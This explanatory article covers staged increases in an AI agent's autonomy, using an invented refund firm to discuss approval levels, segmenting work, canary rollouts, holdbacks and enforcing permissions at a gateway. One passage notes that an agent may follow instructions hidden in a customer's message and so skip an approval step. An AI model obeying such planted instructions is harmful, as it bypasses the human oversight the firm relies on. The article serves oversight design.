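# Raising an AI agent's autonomy in stages: segment-by-segment rollout, fallback and re-auditing

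## What an autonomy level is, and what changes when it rises

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to act as well as answer, with tools for tasks such as looking up a record, sending a message or moving money. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person checks it, and any organisation that uses an agent has to set this level. The organisation can start low, raise the level in one part of the work at a time, and keep the earlier, more supervised routine ready in case it needs to switch back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this approach graduated autonomy and advises developers to relax approval requirements based on an agent's recorded performance.

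*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its models, notes that the field has not agreed on a definition of an agent. The study defines one as an AI system with tools for taking actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, also requires an agent to perceive its surroundings, reason and plan. The difference seldom matters for oversight, because the need for a check comes from the agent's actions.

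In this invented example, a firm receives 6,000 refund requests a week in three queues: 4,000 about late deliveries, 1,500 about damaged goods and 500 about billing disputes. Its agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and works out a refund. An employee needs 8 minutes to handle a request by hand, but only 2 minutes to approve or check the agent's refund.

### The four levels

At Level 0 (shadow), the agent only records the refund it would have paid, staff handle the request by hand, and the firm compares the two. At Level 1 (approve first), a person approves every refund before it is paid. At Level 2 (review all afterwards), the agent pays at once and a person checks every payment later. At Level 3 (review a sample), the agent pays at once, but people check only a sample, say one payment in twenty. Each segment of the work, such as a queue, a region or a type of action, can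 have its own level. Moving a segment up is a promotion, and moving it down is a demotion.

Other papers make similar distinctions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, lists approval before execution and review after it as common patterns. It adds a third, the escalation trigger, which halts an otherwise free-running agent when a risk signal appears. The refund firm could use one at Level 3 to make every large refund wait for a person, in effect giving large refunds their own level. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, has a ladder on which the human role ranges from applying every change to auditing samples. A higher rung gives the agent more freedom than Level 3, because the agent merges and deploys code within a policy and people review only the audit record.

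Each level describes what people do, so it is accurate only to the extent that they do it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that where human approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration indicates. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how approvals become a formality. People who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

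Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action. That rate could reflect a very good agent or very inattentive reviewers. To distinguish between these, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding session and changed one prompt in each session to show a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

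Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with no project of their own at stake, and refund staff who answer for real money may review more carefully. The decline within a session is still a warning for any Level 1 queue, where a reviewer who spends 2 minutes on each case reaches the fiftieth refund in 100 minutes. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that Level 1 is working. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also calls for measuring how long each approval takes and what share of proposals reviewers edit or reject, and for a test with deliberately wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can do damage.

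### Permission and capability

An autonomy level is a permission, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of skill, partly because of how autonomy is tested. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

Zheng and colleagues give each system two ratings. The capability rating runs from C1, for a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, for a system that can run a whole operation. The allowed-autonomy rating runs from A1, where people do the work and call on the agent for single tasks, to A5, where people only set policy. Assessors rate capability first, which limits how much autonomy they can allow. They then set the allowed level by weighing the possible damage, how reversible it would be, and who would be accountable for it. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1,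 they send the system back for redesign.

One of ExxonMobil's agents finds gaps in sensor data from drilling operations, traces their causes in job logs and starts repair jobs. It rates C4 for capability because it breaks a broad goal into steps and directs several sub-agents. That is high enough for A4, where people set goals and constraints but don't supervise the steps. The company runs it at A3, with a supervisor approving consequential actions, because a repair job without oversight can corrupt the data systems downstream. A second system, which helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year, rates C3. It runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The practical advantage of keeping two scales is that the company can move the data agent between A2 and A3 without rating its capability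 again. Neither case compares error rates at different autonomy levels, so the paper is evidence that a large company can set an agent's permissions separately from its capability rating, but not that doing so prevents harm.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also treat autonomy as a design decision but tie it less closely to capability. A strong agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have a good deal if its tasks are simple and narrow. On that view, an agent too weak for billing disputes might still do well enough on late deliveries. This seems compatible with ExxonMobil's ceiling as long as the assessors judge capability against the work in the late-delivery queue rather than against agents in general.

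Usage data support the same conclusion. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, and the growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were granting freedom that existing models could already have used. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the product and its user base were also changing, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The study's data on approvals are more direct evidence about permission. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

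Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, and takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring is useful in long coding sessions but less useful for refunds, which happen too quickly to interrupt.

Raising the autonomy level doesn't change whether an action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, while the design of the autonomy determines whether a person must approve the action. A wrong refund paid at Level 3 is no harder to recover than the same refund paid at Level 1, but more wrong refunds may go out at Level 3 before anyone has looked at them.

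In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a practitioner's guide for software engineers, Osmani (2026) warns that teams that forget the distinction treat a high level as a status symbol and give their agents more freedom than their checking can support.

### Five roles for the user

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. Feng and colleagues built a scale for AI agents around the part that the user plays, in ascending order of autonomy:

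- An operator makes the plans and decisions and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant leaves the work to the agent and supplies preferences and expertise when it asks for them.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control.

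Level 1 is closer to this scale's operator step than to its approver step, even though a person must approve every action. An operator's agent also proposes actions and waits for the user, although the refund agent does more of the thinking. At the approver step, the second highest, the user signs off only a few important actions. Levels 2 and 3 are both closest to the observer step, except that the firm's reviewers can correct a refund afterwards. The scale describes one user's role in one task, but a refund department handles thousands of similar tasks a week, so it needs to know how many of them a person checks, and when.

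*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five roles to 30 agent products and found that one product can cover much of the scale. Ordinary chat is at the lowest level, while a "deep research" mode in the same product reaches the third to fifth. Business platforms vary similarly. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but agents that start automatically after an event can work in the background without it. The autonomy level therefore depends on how the customer has configured the product, and the product's name is a poor guide to it.

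### Other rollouts that proceed in stages

Software companies also release new versions gradually. In a canary release, they send a small share of traffic to the new version, watch for faults and then increase the share. AI developers sometimes release a model in stages as well, first to selected testers, then to some customers, then to everyone. These methods change which version runs or who has access to it, whereas raising an agent's autonomy changes what a person checks. The version and the users can stay the same.

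Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, was first released as a feature and later brought a rise in autonomy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company first offered it as a research preview on its Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow. This staged release kept the old approval prompts for anyone who did not switch auto mode on. Autonomy rose in August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which reduced human approval for users who had not changed their settings. Enterprise customers kept the old default for the time being. Users on every plan could still choose manual approval, and the software returns to it automatically after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

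Evidence for one kind of rollout does not carry over to another. A canary release can show that a new version of the refund agent crashes no more often than the old one, but that is little evidence that the agent can issue refunds without approval. Rollback restores an earlier version of the software, while fallback returns a segment to its earlier autonomy level, and neither recovers money the agent has already paid.

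### What a higher level saves

For the 4,000 late-delivery requests, the firm's weekly staff time works out as follows.

| Level | Requests that staff handle or check | Minutes each | Hours a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, shadow | 4,000 | 8 | 533 |
| 1, approve first | 4,000 | 2 | 133 |
| 2, review all afterwards | 4,000 | 2 | 133 |
| 3, review a 5% sample | 200 | 2 | about 7 |

These figures leave out the time for comparing proposals at Level 0 and for redoing refunds that a reviewer rejects.

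Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 saves no reviewer time. Customers get refunds sooner because they no longer wait for a review, and reviewers can check cases when it suits them. However, an attentive reviewer who would have stopped a wrong refund at Level 1 finds it at Level 2 only after the customer has the money. The firm still reviews every case, so it knows the correction rate (the share of reviewed refunds that a person had to change or reject) for the whole queue.

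Staff hours fall at Level 3 by about 127 a week, or roughly three full-time jobs, but 3,800 refunds a week go out unchecked. The gap in hours widens with volume. If late-delivery requests doubled, Level 2 would need 267 hours a week and Level 3 about 13. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how, when a firm lets volume grow without adding reviewers or changing the level, agents can produce work faster than people can examine it, and review can become less careful long before any failure reveals the problem.

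Under published frameworks, reliability should decide when an agent moves up. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages, from assisted to governed autonomy, in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. They use a customer-service email agent as an example and make each step depend on demonstrated performance, but note that nobody has yet validated the framework in production. The refund firm has a reason to promote its agent regardless of performance, because promotion saves nearly the same review time whether the agent gets one refund in a thousand wrong or one in twenty. The firm can calculate those hours in advance, while the cost of unseen errors is much harder to estimate.

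The pressure also varies by queue. Level 1 takes the firm 200 hours a week across its three queues, and late delivery accounts for two thirds of that. Moving billing disputes to Level 3 with the same 5% sample would free only about 16 hours.

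## Dividing the work into segments

The refund firm can give its three queues different levels of autonomy only if its software can identify which queue a claim belongs to before the agent acts. "Late delivery, refund under $50" can be a segment because the order record shows the delivery date and the agent has already calculated the amount. The firm cannot use "honest claims" as a segment, because it learns which claims were honest only after it has paid, if at all.

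### Why one level is usually too coarse

If the firm set a single autonomy level for the whole agent, it would have to either keep staff approving 4,000 late-delivery refunds because it did not trust the agent with 500 billing disputes, or let the agent handle billing disputes without approval because it had done well on late deliveries. A single error rate can also hide a change within one segment. Suppose staff correct 80 late-delivery refunds and 20 billing disputes in one week, and 40 and 60 in a week a few months later. The total is 100 both times, but the correction rate for billing disputes has tripled, from 4% to 12%.

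In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns against pooled rates for this reason and recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. Another restart often fixes a mistake in restarting a service, but a mistake in replacing a system's passwords or keys may lock out the people who would repair the damage. Hundreds of successful restarts are therefore no evidence that the agent can handle passwords.

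Other proposals divide the work in similar ways. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) set autonomy separately for each skill. The agent gains autonomy in a skill only with evidence about that skill and a person's authorisation. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) have software teams record an autonomy level for each class of task. In their example, small updates to outside code libraries run without approval, while any change to the login system needs a human-approved plan.

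Nobody has tested these schemes against using a single autonomy level for the whole agent. Díaz and colleagues call their work a first step that still needs empirical validation, and Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of an agent's written advice. The argument for separate levels is based mostly on how much the agent's actions differ.

### Ways to cut the work

Queues are the easiest segments to start with, because each already has its own staff and records. But firms usually create queues to organise staff, so one queue can mix quite different actions. The late-delivery queue might include refunds, vouchers and cancelled orders.

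Work can be divided by region, which separates languages, laws and delivery companies, or by customer group, which limits how many people an early mistake can reach. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the internet infrastructure company releases new software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a firm whose agent handles refunds copied this order, it would get too few requests from employees to learn much, and its least profitable customers would bear most of the agent's early mistakes.

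Dividing by type of action is the most direct way to separate what the firm can undo from what it can't. Whether an action can be undone depends partly on what happens after the agent acts. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes a deployed agent that classified documents and emailed them to staff. The paper rates those emails as reversible because the recipients could correct mistakes, but it would have required a further safeguard if the agent had written directly to an official case record. Users seem to make a similar distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, the wish to approve the agent's work averaged 4.65 for an email task and 2.50 for a recommendation that they could ignore.

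A dollar limit caps the loss on each request but not the total loss. A $5 error on each of 4,000 weekly refunds costs $20,000 a week. Customers who discover the limit may also split a large claim into several small ones.

A firm can combine these divisions, but it will then learn more slowly about each segment. Three queues, two regions and two bands of refund size make twelve segments, and the 500 weekly billing disputes would be split among four of them, averaging 125 each. The combinations also can't always be ranked by autonomy. An agent that may pay refunds of up to $100 in one region has neither more nor less autonomy than one that may pay up to $50 in two. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, allows for this by limiting each dimension of an agent's authority separately, though the approach has so far been tested only on a simulated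 trading system.

### Choosing the first segment

In a good first segment, the firm can undo the agent's actions, errors show up quickly, there are enough cases to learn from, and software can route those cases reliably. The table applies these tests to the three queues, using plausible assumptions about how such a firm works.

| Test | Late deliveries | Damaged goods | Billing disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
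| Undoing a wrong refund | Underpayments are easy to top up; overpayments are hard to recover but small | Harder, because the customer may have thrown the item away | Hardest, because the bank may have reversed the same charge |
| Time until an error shows | Same day, from the delivery record | Days or weeks, after staff inspect the returned item | Weeks, when the bank settles the dispute |
| Requests a week | 4,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
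| Wrong refunds a week, if the agent gets 2% wrong | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Routing | By dates in the order record | By the customer's description and photo | By the customer's description, which often fits another queue too |

The order is therefore late deliveries, then damaged goods, then billing disputes. Late deliveries also offer the largest saving in staff time, so the firm has a financial reason to start with the same segment that the tests favor. If billing disputes were the largest queue, it would have a financial reason to start there instead.

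When the tests conflict, reversibility should count most. A firm can make up for low volume by waiting longer, but waiting doesn't make a payment easier to recover. Jarmak points out that a deployment may never produce enough cases to rule out rare, serious failures, and keeps human approval permanently for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage. Under that rule, billing disputes might stay at Level 1 permanently.

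Routing deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a misrouted case gets the wrong level of supervision. If 2% of damaged-goods requests are sent to the late-delivery queue, the agent handles 30 a week at an autonomy level the firm never approved for damaged-goods requests. The document agent in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* passed an item to an expert whenever its confidence in the classification fell below a threshold. The refund firm could similarly send unclear requests to a separate queue at Level 1.

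### From one segment to the next

Starting with the easiest segment has a drawback: success there is weak evidence about harder work. The argument for extending a level from segment A to segment B has several premises:

1. The agent made few errors in A.
2. The cases in B are similar in the ways that affect its accuracy.
3. It uses the same tools and policies in B.
4. Reviewers in B are as likely to catch an error.
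5. An error in B costs no more.

Only the first premise is about A's record. Shajari makes a similar distinction between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to the present situation. A careful trial in A can remain valid for years and still not apply to B.

Public policy researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a policy that worked in one place will work in another. According to a World Bank blog post on their book *Evidence-Based Policy*, Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie require that the policy worked somewhere, that it can play the same causal role in the new place, and that the conditions it depends on are present there. They reject the usual advice to look for a "sufficiently similar" population because it leaves open which similarities matter.

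Suppose the refund firm expands into a second region, with a different language and refund law, and wants the agent to start at Level 3 on late-delivery complaints there. The second premise is already doubtful, because the agent may misread complaints in the new language.

The third can fail even when the tools have the same names. The delivery company in the new region might record a parcel as delivered when it reaches a pickup point, days before the customer collects it. Cartwright and Hardie describe a comparable failure in a nutrition programme that taught mothers how to feed their families better. Malnutrition fell in Tamil Nadu, but the programme had little success in Bangladesh because mothers-in-law were in charge of handing out food there. The refund policy may not carry over either. If the new law requires a refund after two days and the home policy allows five, the agent will wrongly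 refuse customers even though it is following its instructions.

For the fourth premise, the firm needs reviewers who can read the language and know the law. Without them, the correction rate in the new region could be low because reviewers miss the errors. Cartwright and Hardie also describe a shortage of qualified staff. Smaller school classes improved reading in a Tennessee experiment but not in California, which lacked the spare rooms and qualified teachers that the Tennessee schools had.

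The fifth premise is false if the new region fines firms for refusing valid claims. If an error there costs ten times as much, an agent with a 2% error rate in its home region would need a 0.2% error rate in the new one to keep the expected loss per refund the same.

Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, break a policy into causal steps and ask what each step needs, what could stop it and what could protect it. This is more practical than judging overall similarity. For a late-delivery refund, the agent identifies the order, looks up the delivery date, compares it with the promised date, applies the refund rule and pays. The delivery record and the refund rule are different in the second region, so the firm should first test how the agent looks up the date and applies the rule. A safeguard could send the request to a person if the agent finds no delivery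 date.

#### Subgroups behind a good average

The same argument can fail within a single queue. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 weekly late-delivery requests concern orders that arrived in several parcels, and the agent checks only the first parcel's date. It gets 20% of these wrong, or 40 a week, and 1% of the other 3,800, or 38 a week. The overall error rate is just under 2%, which looks fine despite the 20% rate for multi-parcel orders. At Level 3, a 5% sample would include about ten of these orders a week, with about two errors among them, and a reviewer could easily treat those as ordinary mistakes. The order record shows the number of parcels, so the firm can make these orders a separate segment and leave them at Level 1.

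An average across several aspects of quality can also be misleading, as in Weber and Taneja's pilot. When the questions moved to a new topic, the agent's mean score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, but its score for giving a clear and realistic next step was only 0.770. The pilot used about 40 questions and another AI model as the judge, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

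#### How much evidence carries over

People tend to carry over too much of their belief about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy was different for each task. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They then adjusted to new evidence at about half the rate that Bayesian reasoning would require.

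For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers across 79 tasks. They found that more capable models can do worse on the cases people choose to give them, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, because the models' strengths don't match people's expectations. Both studies concern individual judgement, and a firm with good records could do better, but they are still a reason to write down the premises before promoting a second queue.

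Jarmak takes the strictest view, that an agent's record on one class of action never counts as evidence for another. That seems right for late deliveries and billing disputes, which have little in common. It is probably too strict for two regions with the same language, law and delivery company, where the agent performs the same steps with the same tools. The record in one region can reasonably shorten the trial in the other, but the second region still needs some evidence of its own, and how much is a question of sample size.

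### Faults that reach every segment

Segments limit the damage from a fault only when the fault stays within one segment. All three refund queues use the same model, order lookup, payment tool and refund policy. If each queue had an independent 1% chance of a serious fault in a given month, all three would fail together about once in a million months. If the faults came from one shared policy document, all three could fail together in 1% of months.

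Exposure to a shared fault therefore grows with each promotion. Suppose requests arrive evenly through the week and reviews run one day behind payments. If only late deliveries were above Level 1, a fault that made every refund wrong would produce about 570 bad payments before anyone noticed. Also promoting damaged goods would raise the figure to about 790, and then promoting billing disputes would raise it to about 860. Reviewers protect the queues still at Level 1, unless the fault is in a policy document they also follow.

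This kind of fault also matters more as autonomy rises. Zheng and colleagues expect that once people stop supervising individual steps, failures will come from errors in the system's design rather than mistakes in carrying out a task. A design error can repeat in every segment that shares the design.

Large software outages at Google and Cloudflare show how a staged rollout can miss a shared fault. According to Google's report on its June 12, 2025 outage, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had released new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, which nobody made during the rollout. When someone later made such a change, which contained unintended blank fields, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds and the software crashed in every region. Google says in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* that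 a switch for enabling the feature region by region would have caught the problem in staging.

Similarly, Cloudflare released software in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network at once. On November 18, 2025, an automatic update to its bot detection caused about two hours and ten minutes of significant failures, and a change to a security tool caused a second outage on December 5. Cloudflare responded by staging configuration changes too and planning for failures that spread from one service to another. In May 2026, it reported that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages.

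The refund firm should likewise try a new refund policy in one segment before applying it everywhere, even if every segment already runs at Level 3. It may also take longer to notice a mistake than Google or Cloudflare did, because a wrong refund looks like any other payment until someone checks it, while a crash is obvious within minutes.

### When one queue changes another

Promoting a queue can also change which requests reach the others. Once late-delivery refunds are immediate, customers whose item arrived both late and damaged have a reason to complain about the delay instead of the damage. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 damaged-goods customers do this each week, all with simple claims that the agent would have handled correctly. Staff still correct 60 damaged-goods refunds a week, as they did before, but now out of 1,200, so the correction rate rises from 4% to 5% although the agent has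 not changed.

Some customers may complain to both queues about the same order. At Level 1, a reviewer might notice that the firm has already paid a refund. At Level 3, the agent could pay twice unless it checks all queues for earlier refunds on the order. The firm therefore needs to watch neighbouring queues after promoting a queue, including those whose level has not changed.

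## Moving one segment to a higher level

Suppose the refund firm wants its agent to pay late-delivery refunds without waiting for approval, which means moving the queue from Level 0 to Level 2. A careful firm would do this in stages like these rather than by changing one setting all at once. Each stage exposes the agent to something the earlier ones left out. The durations are plausible examples, since they depend on how much evidence the firm wants.

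| Weeks | Stage | Refunds a week paid without prior approval | Staff hours a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Shadow (Level 0) | 0 | 533 |
| 3–6 | Approve first (Level 1) | 0 | 133 |
| 7–8 | 5% of requests at Level 2, the rest at Level 1 | 200 | 133 |
| 9–10 | 25% at Level 2 | 1,000 | 133 |
| From 11 | 95% at Level 2 | 3,800 | 133 |

The cutover is when live work starts running at the new level. Here it happens in week 7 for the first 200 requests, and later for the others.

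### Freezing the configuration

Before the shadow run, the firm freezes everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, because a record of good decisions is evidence only about the version of the agent that made them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists the model, prompt, memory, tools, the logic that coordinates the steps, and the constraints on what the agent may do. For the refund agent, that means the prompt, order lookup, payment tool, refund limit, refund policy and a snapshot of the model. A snapshot is one fixed version, unlike an alias, which is a name the provider can switch to a different version. The firm can also check its own files for edits every day by computing a hash, a short code that changes if the files change.

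An agent that keeps notes on past cases changes slightly each week even if nobody has modified it, so the firm should make the notes read-only during the trial.

Even a small edit to the prompt during the trial can be risky. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists treating prompt changes as low-risk as a common mistake. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design for agents that earn wider permissions, every change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers a new round of tests. A single unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack blocks the release.

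### Shadow, then approval

During the shadow run, the firm should save each proposed refund when the agent works it out. *Safe Rollout*, GitHub's guidance for automated agent workflows, warns against reconstructing predictions from logs afterwards. A parcel in transit on Tuesday may have arrived by Wednesday, so an agent rerun on Wednesday would have information it lacked the day before.

When the agent and the staff disagree, sometimes the staff are wrong or either answer is acceptable. Suppose they disagree on 140 of the 4,000 requests in a week. A senior employee reviews those cases without knowing who gave which answer, and finds the agent wrong in 80, the staff wrong in 45, and either answer acceptable in 15. The agent's error rate is then 2% rather than 3.5%, plus any mistakes it shares with the staff. To find those, the firm has to check some of the cases where they agreed.

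The firm might ask another AI model to make this comparison, but it would need to check that model too. Lonkar simulated harmful updates that lowered performance by 0.10 and an automated judge that scored them 0.25 too high. A rule that used the judge's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while a rule that corrected for the judge's bias using a trusted reference accepted none. The data are synthetic, and when the judge scored updates only 0.10 too high, neither rule accepted a harmful one.

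The shadow run doesn't test the payment itself. GitHub's rollout sequence has an extra stage for testing this kind of action. The sequence starts with a report-only mode, followed by a "staged" mode that previews proposed changes, then "shadow evaluation", which makes real changes to a disposable copy, and finally direct changes to the live system. Despite the names, the staged mode is a closer match to Level 0 than shadow evaluation is. The preview lets people examine the agent's judgement, while the disposable copy lets them test permissions and the handling of duplicates. The refund firm could get the same benefit by sending the agent's payments to a test copy of its payment system.

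Live inputs can also reveal faults that isolated tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested upgrades to a simulated robot's skills. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and running the new version alongside the old one found the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing. The researchers had built the faulty upgrades themselves, so the 40% depends on which faults they chose.

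At Level 1, customers receive real refunds based on the agent's answers for the first time, and reviewers see those answers before forming their own. The shadow error rate can therefore be used to check the reviewers. If the agent got 2% of requests wrong in shadow but reviewers correct only 1% at Level 1, the agent probably hasn't improved, because it is frozen. Unless the requests have become easier, reviewers are more likely letting about 40 wrong refunds through each week.

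### The first live share

For the cutover, the firm can use a canary release, as in software, and apply the higher autonomy level to a small share of the work first. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing that share with the rest of the service, which acts as the control. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of its requests receives 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. If the refund agent got 20% of refunds wrong at Level 2, moving only 5% of them to that level would limit the bad payments to 40 a week instead of 800.

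AWS also recommends starting new behaviour at 5–10% of traffic. The firm should choose its 5% at random, preferably by customer account so that each customer always gets the same treatment. If it chose only the smallest refunds or Monday's requests, it would learn little about larger refunds or requests made on other days.

The live share can expose faults that were hidden at Level 1. At Level 1, a reviewer's click sends each payment once. At Level 2, the agent sends the payment itself, and may send it again if the payment system is slow to confirm. Each payment looks correct to a reviewer, so the finance team finds the duplicates only when it reconciles the bank account at the end of the week. The live share also shows whether staff can recover the money when they correct a refund after payment.

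The firm then waits before it widens the share. According to Graphite, a company that makes code-review tools, Amazon's software teams typically wait at least an hour after updating the first machine and at least 12 hours after updating the first group of regions. They can also require a minimum number of requests, so that a quiet night doesn't count as a test. Those waits are suitable for detecting crashes. The refund firm needs at least a full week, because weekend requests may differ from weekday ones and the bank reconciliation is weekly.

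Some problems depend on scale, so the firm goes to 25% before 95%. At Level 2, customers already have their money, so a backlog of reviews can grow without the complaints it would cause at Level 1. Customers may also behave differently once almost every claim brings an immediate payment.

At each step, the firm records the configuration's hash, the share and level, the start time, the results it relied on, who authorised the step and who may stop it. Lonkar recommends a similar record and gives each update one of four states:

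- **Candidate:** the developers have frozen the proposed version.
- **Audit-passed:** it has met the statistical tests and the mandatory checks, such as limits on its permissions.
- **Canary:** it runs with limited traffic, permissions or workload.
- **Committed:** it has met the canary criteria and becomes the lasting configuration.

Lonkar designed these states for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories or tools. Such an agent must not change itself during the canary, because the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed the audit. Lonkar has not tested the scheme on a real agent. The states also describe versions rather than permissions, so the refund firm would need to record the autonomy level separately.

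### Enforcing the level outside the agent

A prompt that tells the agent to wait for approval is weak protection, because the agent may overlook the instruction or follow a contrary one hidden in a customer's message. AWS's design therefore puts the control at a gateway, a separate program that every tool call must pass through. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule always overrides "permit" rules.

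The design has four tiers. At T1, the agent can only read and list information. At T2, it can also write, but a person approves high-risk actions. At T3, it can execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review. At T4, it has full access, and people audit its actions only afterwards. A "forbid" rule blocks the T1 agent from writing, executing or deleting. Promotion removes that rule, and demotion restores it. The gateway also omits blocked tools from the agent's tool list.

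The refund firm could set up its levels similarly. At Level 0, no rule permits the payment tool. At Level 1, a rule permits payments that carry a reviewer's approval. At Level 2, another rule permits payments without approval for late-delivery orders under $50 in the chosen 5%. The gateway should get the queue and the customer's group from the order system. If it relied on the agent's description, an agent that mistook a billing dispute for a late delivery would pass the mistake on to the gateway.

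The rules can contain mistakes too. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which introduces the language the rules are written in, describes an example rule as letting one named employee process refunds of "$500 or less". The rule itself permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a way to look for such mistakes. The gateway applies a new rule to live requests and records which decisions it would have changed, but doesn't enforce the rule until someone activates it. Activation takes a few seconds.

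A gateway can stop a $60 refund when the limit is $50, but it can't check whether a $40 refund is correct. It also can't stop refunds if the agent can reach the payment system another way. AWS reports no results from its design, which scores the whole agent on its last 50 actions. If the refund agent handled all three queues, 50 requests would arrive in about an hour and a half, and only about four would be billing disputes. The firm would do better to copy the gateway but set autonomy levels separately for each queue.

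### The holdback

From week 11, the firm keeps 200 of the 4,000 weekly requests at Level 1. This holdback, the share of a promoted segment kept at the earlier level, gives the firm a comparison and keeps staff in practice.

Suppose reviewers corrected 2% of refunds before the promotion and correct 3.5% of Level 2 refunds in December. A comparison of the two periods would blame the promotion for the whole increase, although December also brings more parcels and different customers. Google calls before-and-after comparisons risky because they make it harder to attribute a change to its cause. The holdback goes through the same December, so the firm can subtract:

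effect of the promotion = correction rate at Level 2 − correction rate in the holdback, over the same weeks

If the holdback also shows 3.5%, the likely cause is the season or the customers. If it still shows 2%, the likely cause is the promotion. If it shows 3%, the promotion accounts for half a percentage point and the season for one percentage point.

One week is too short for this comparison. In a weekly holdback of 200, correction rates of 2% and 3.5% amount to four and seven corrections, a difference that could easily be chance. Over eight weeks the counts would be 32 and 56, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

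The frozen agent can do worse at a higher level because of duplicate payments or changes in what customers claim. The correction rate can also fall without the agent making fewer errors, because reviewers may overlook a small error once the customer has the money. Recovering the money is more trouble than editing a proposal. To check for this, a second reviewer could examine some refunds from both groups without knowing which group each came from.

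The holdback can't reveal a fault that affects both groups equally, such as a mistake in the refund policy. Google's automated tool for judging canaries has the same limitation. According to the *acmqueue* article *canary analysis* (2018), the tool checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy. The firm therefore has to watch the overall correction rate as well as the difference between the groups.

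At Level 2 the holdback takes no extra reviewer time, because people check every refund anyway. If the rest of the queue later moved to Level 3, holding back the 200 requests would take reviewers about 6 more hours a week than moving them too.

### One change at a time

Suppose the firm adopts a new model in week 7, just as it moves the first 5% to Level 2, and the correction rate in that group rises to 4%. The new model may be worse at late deliveries, or the cause may be the change of level. Comparing the group with the requests still at Level 1 won't show which if those run on the old model, because the two groups then differ in both model and level. The firm doesn't know whether to restore the old model or the old level, and its shadow and approval results all come from the model it has just replaced.

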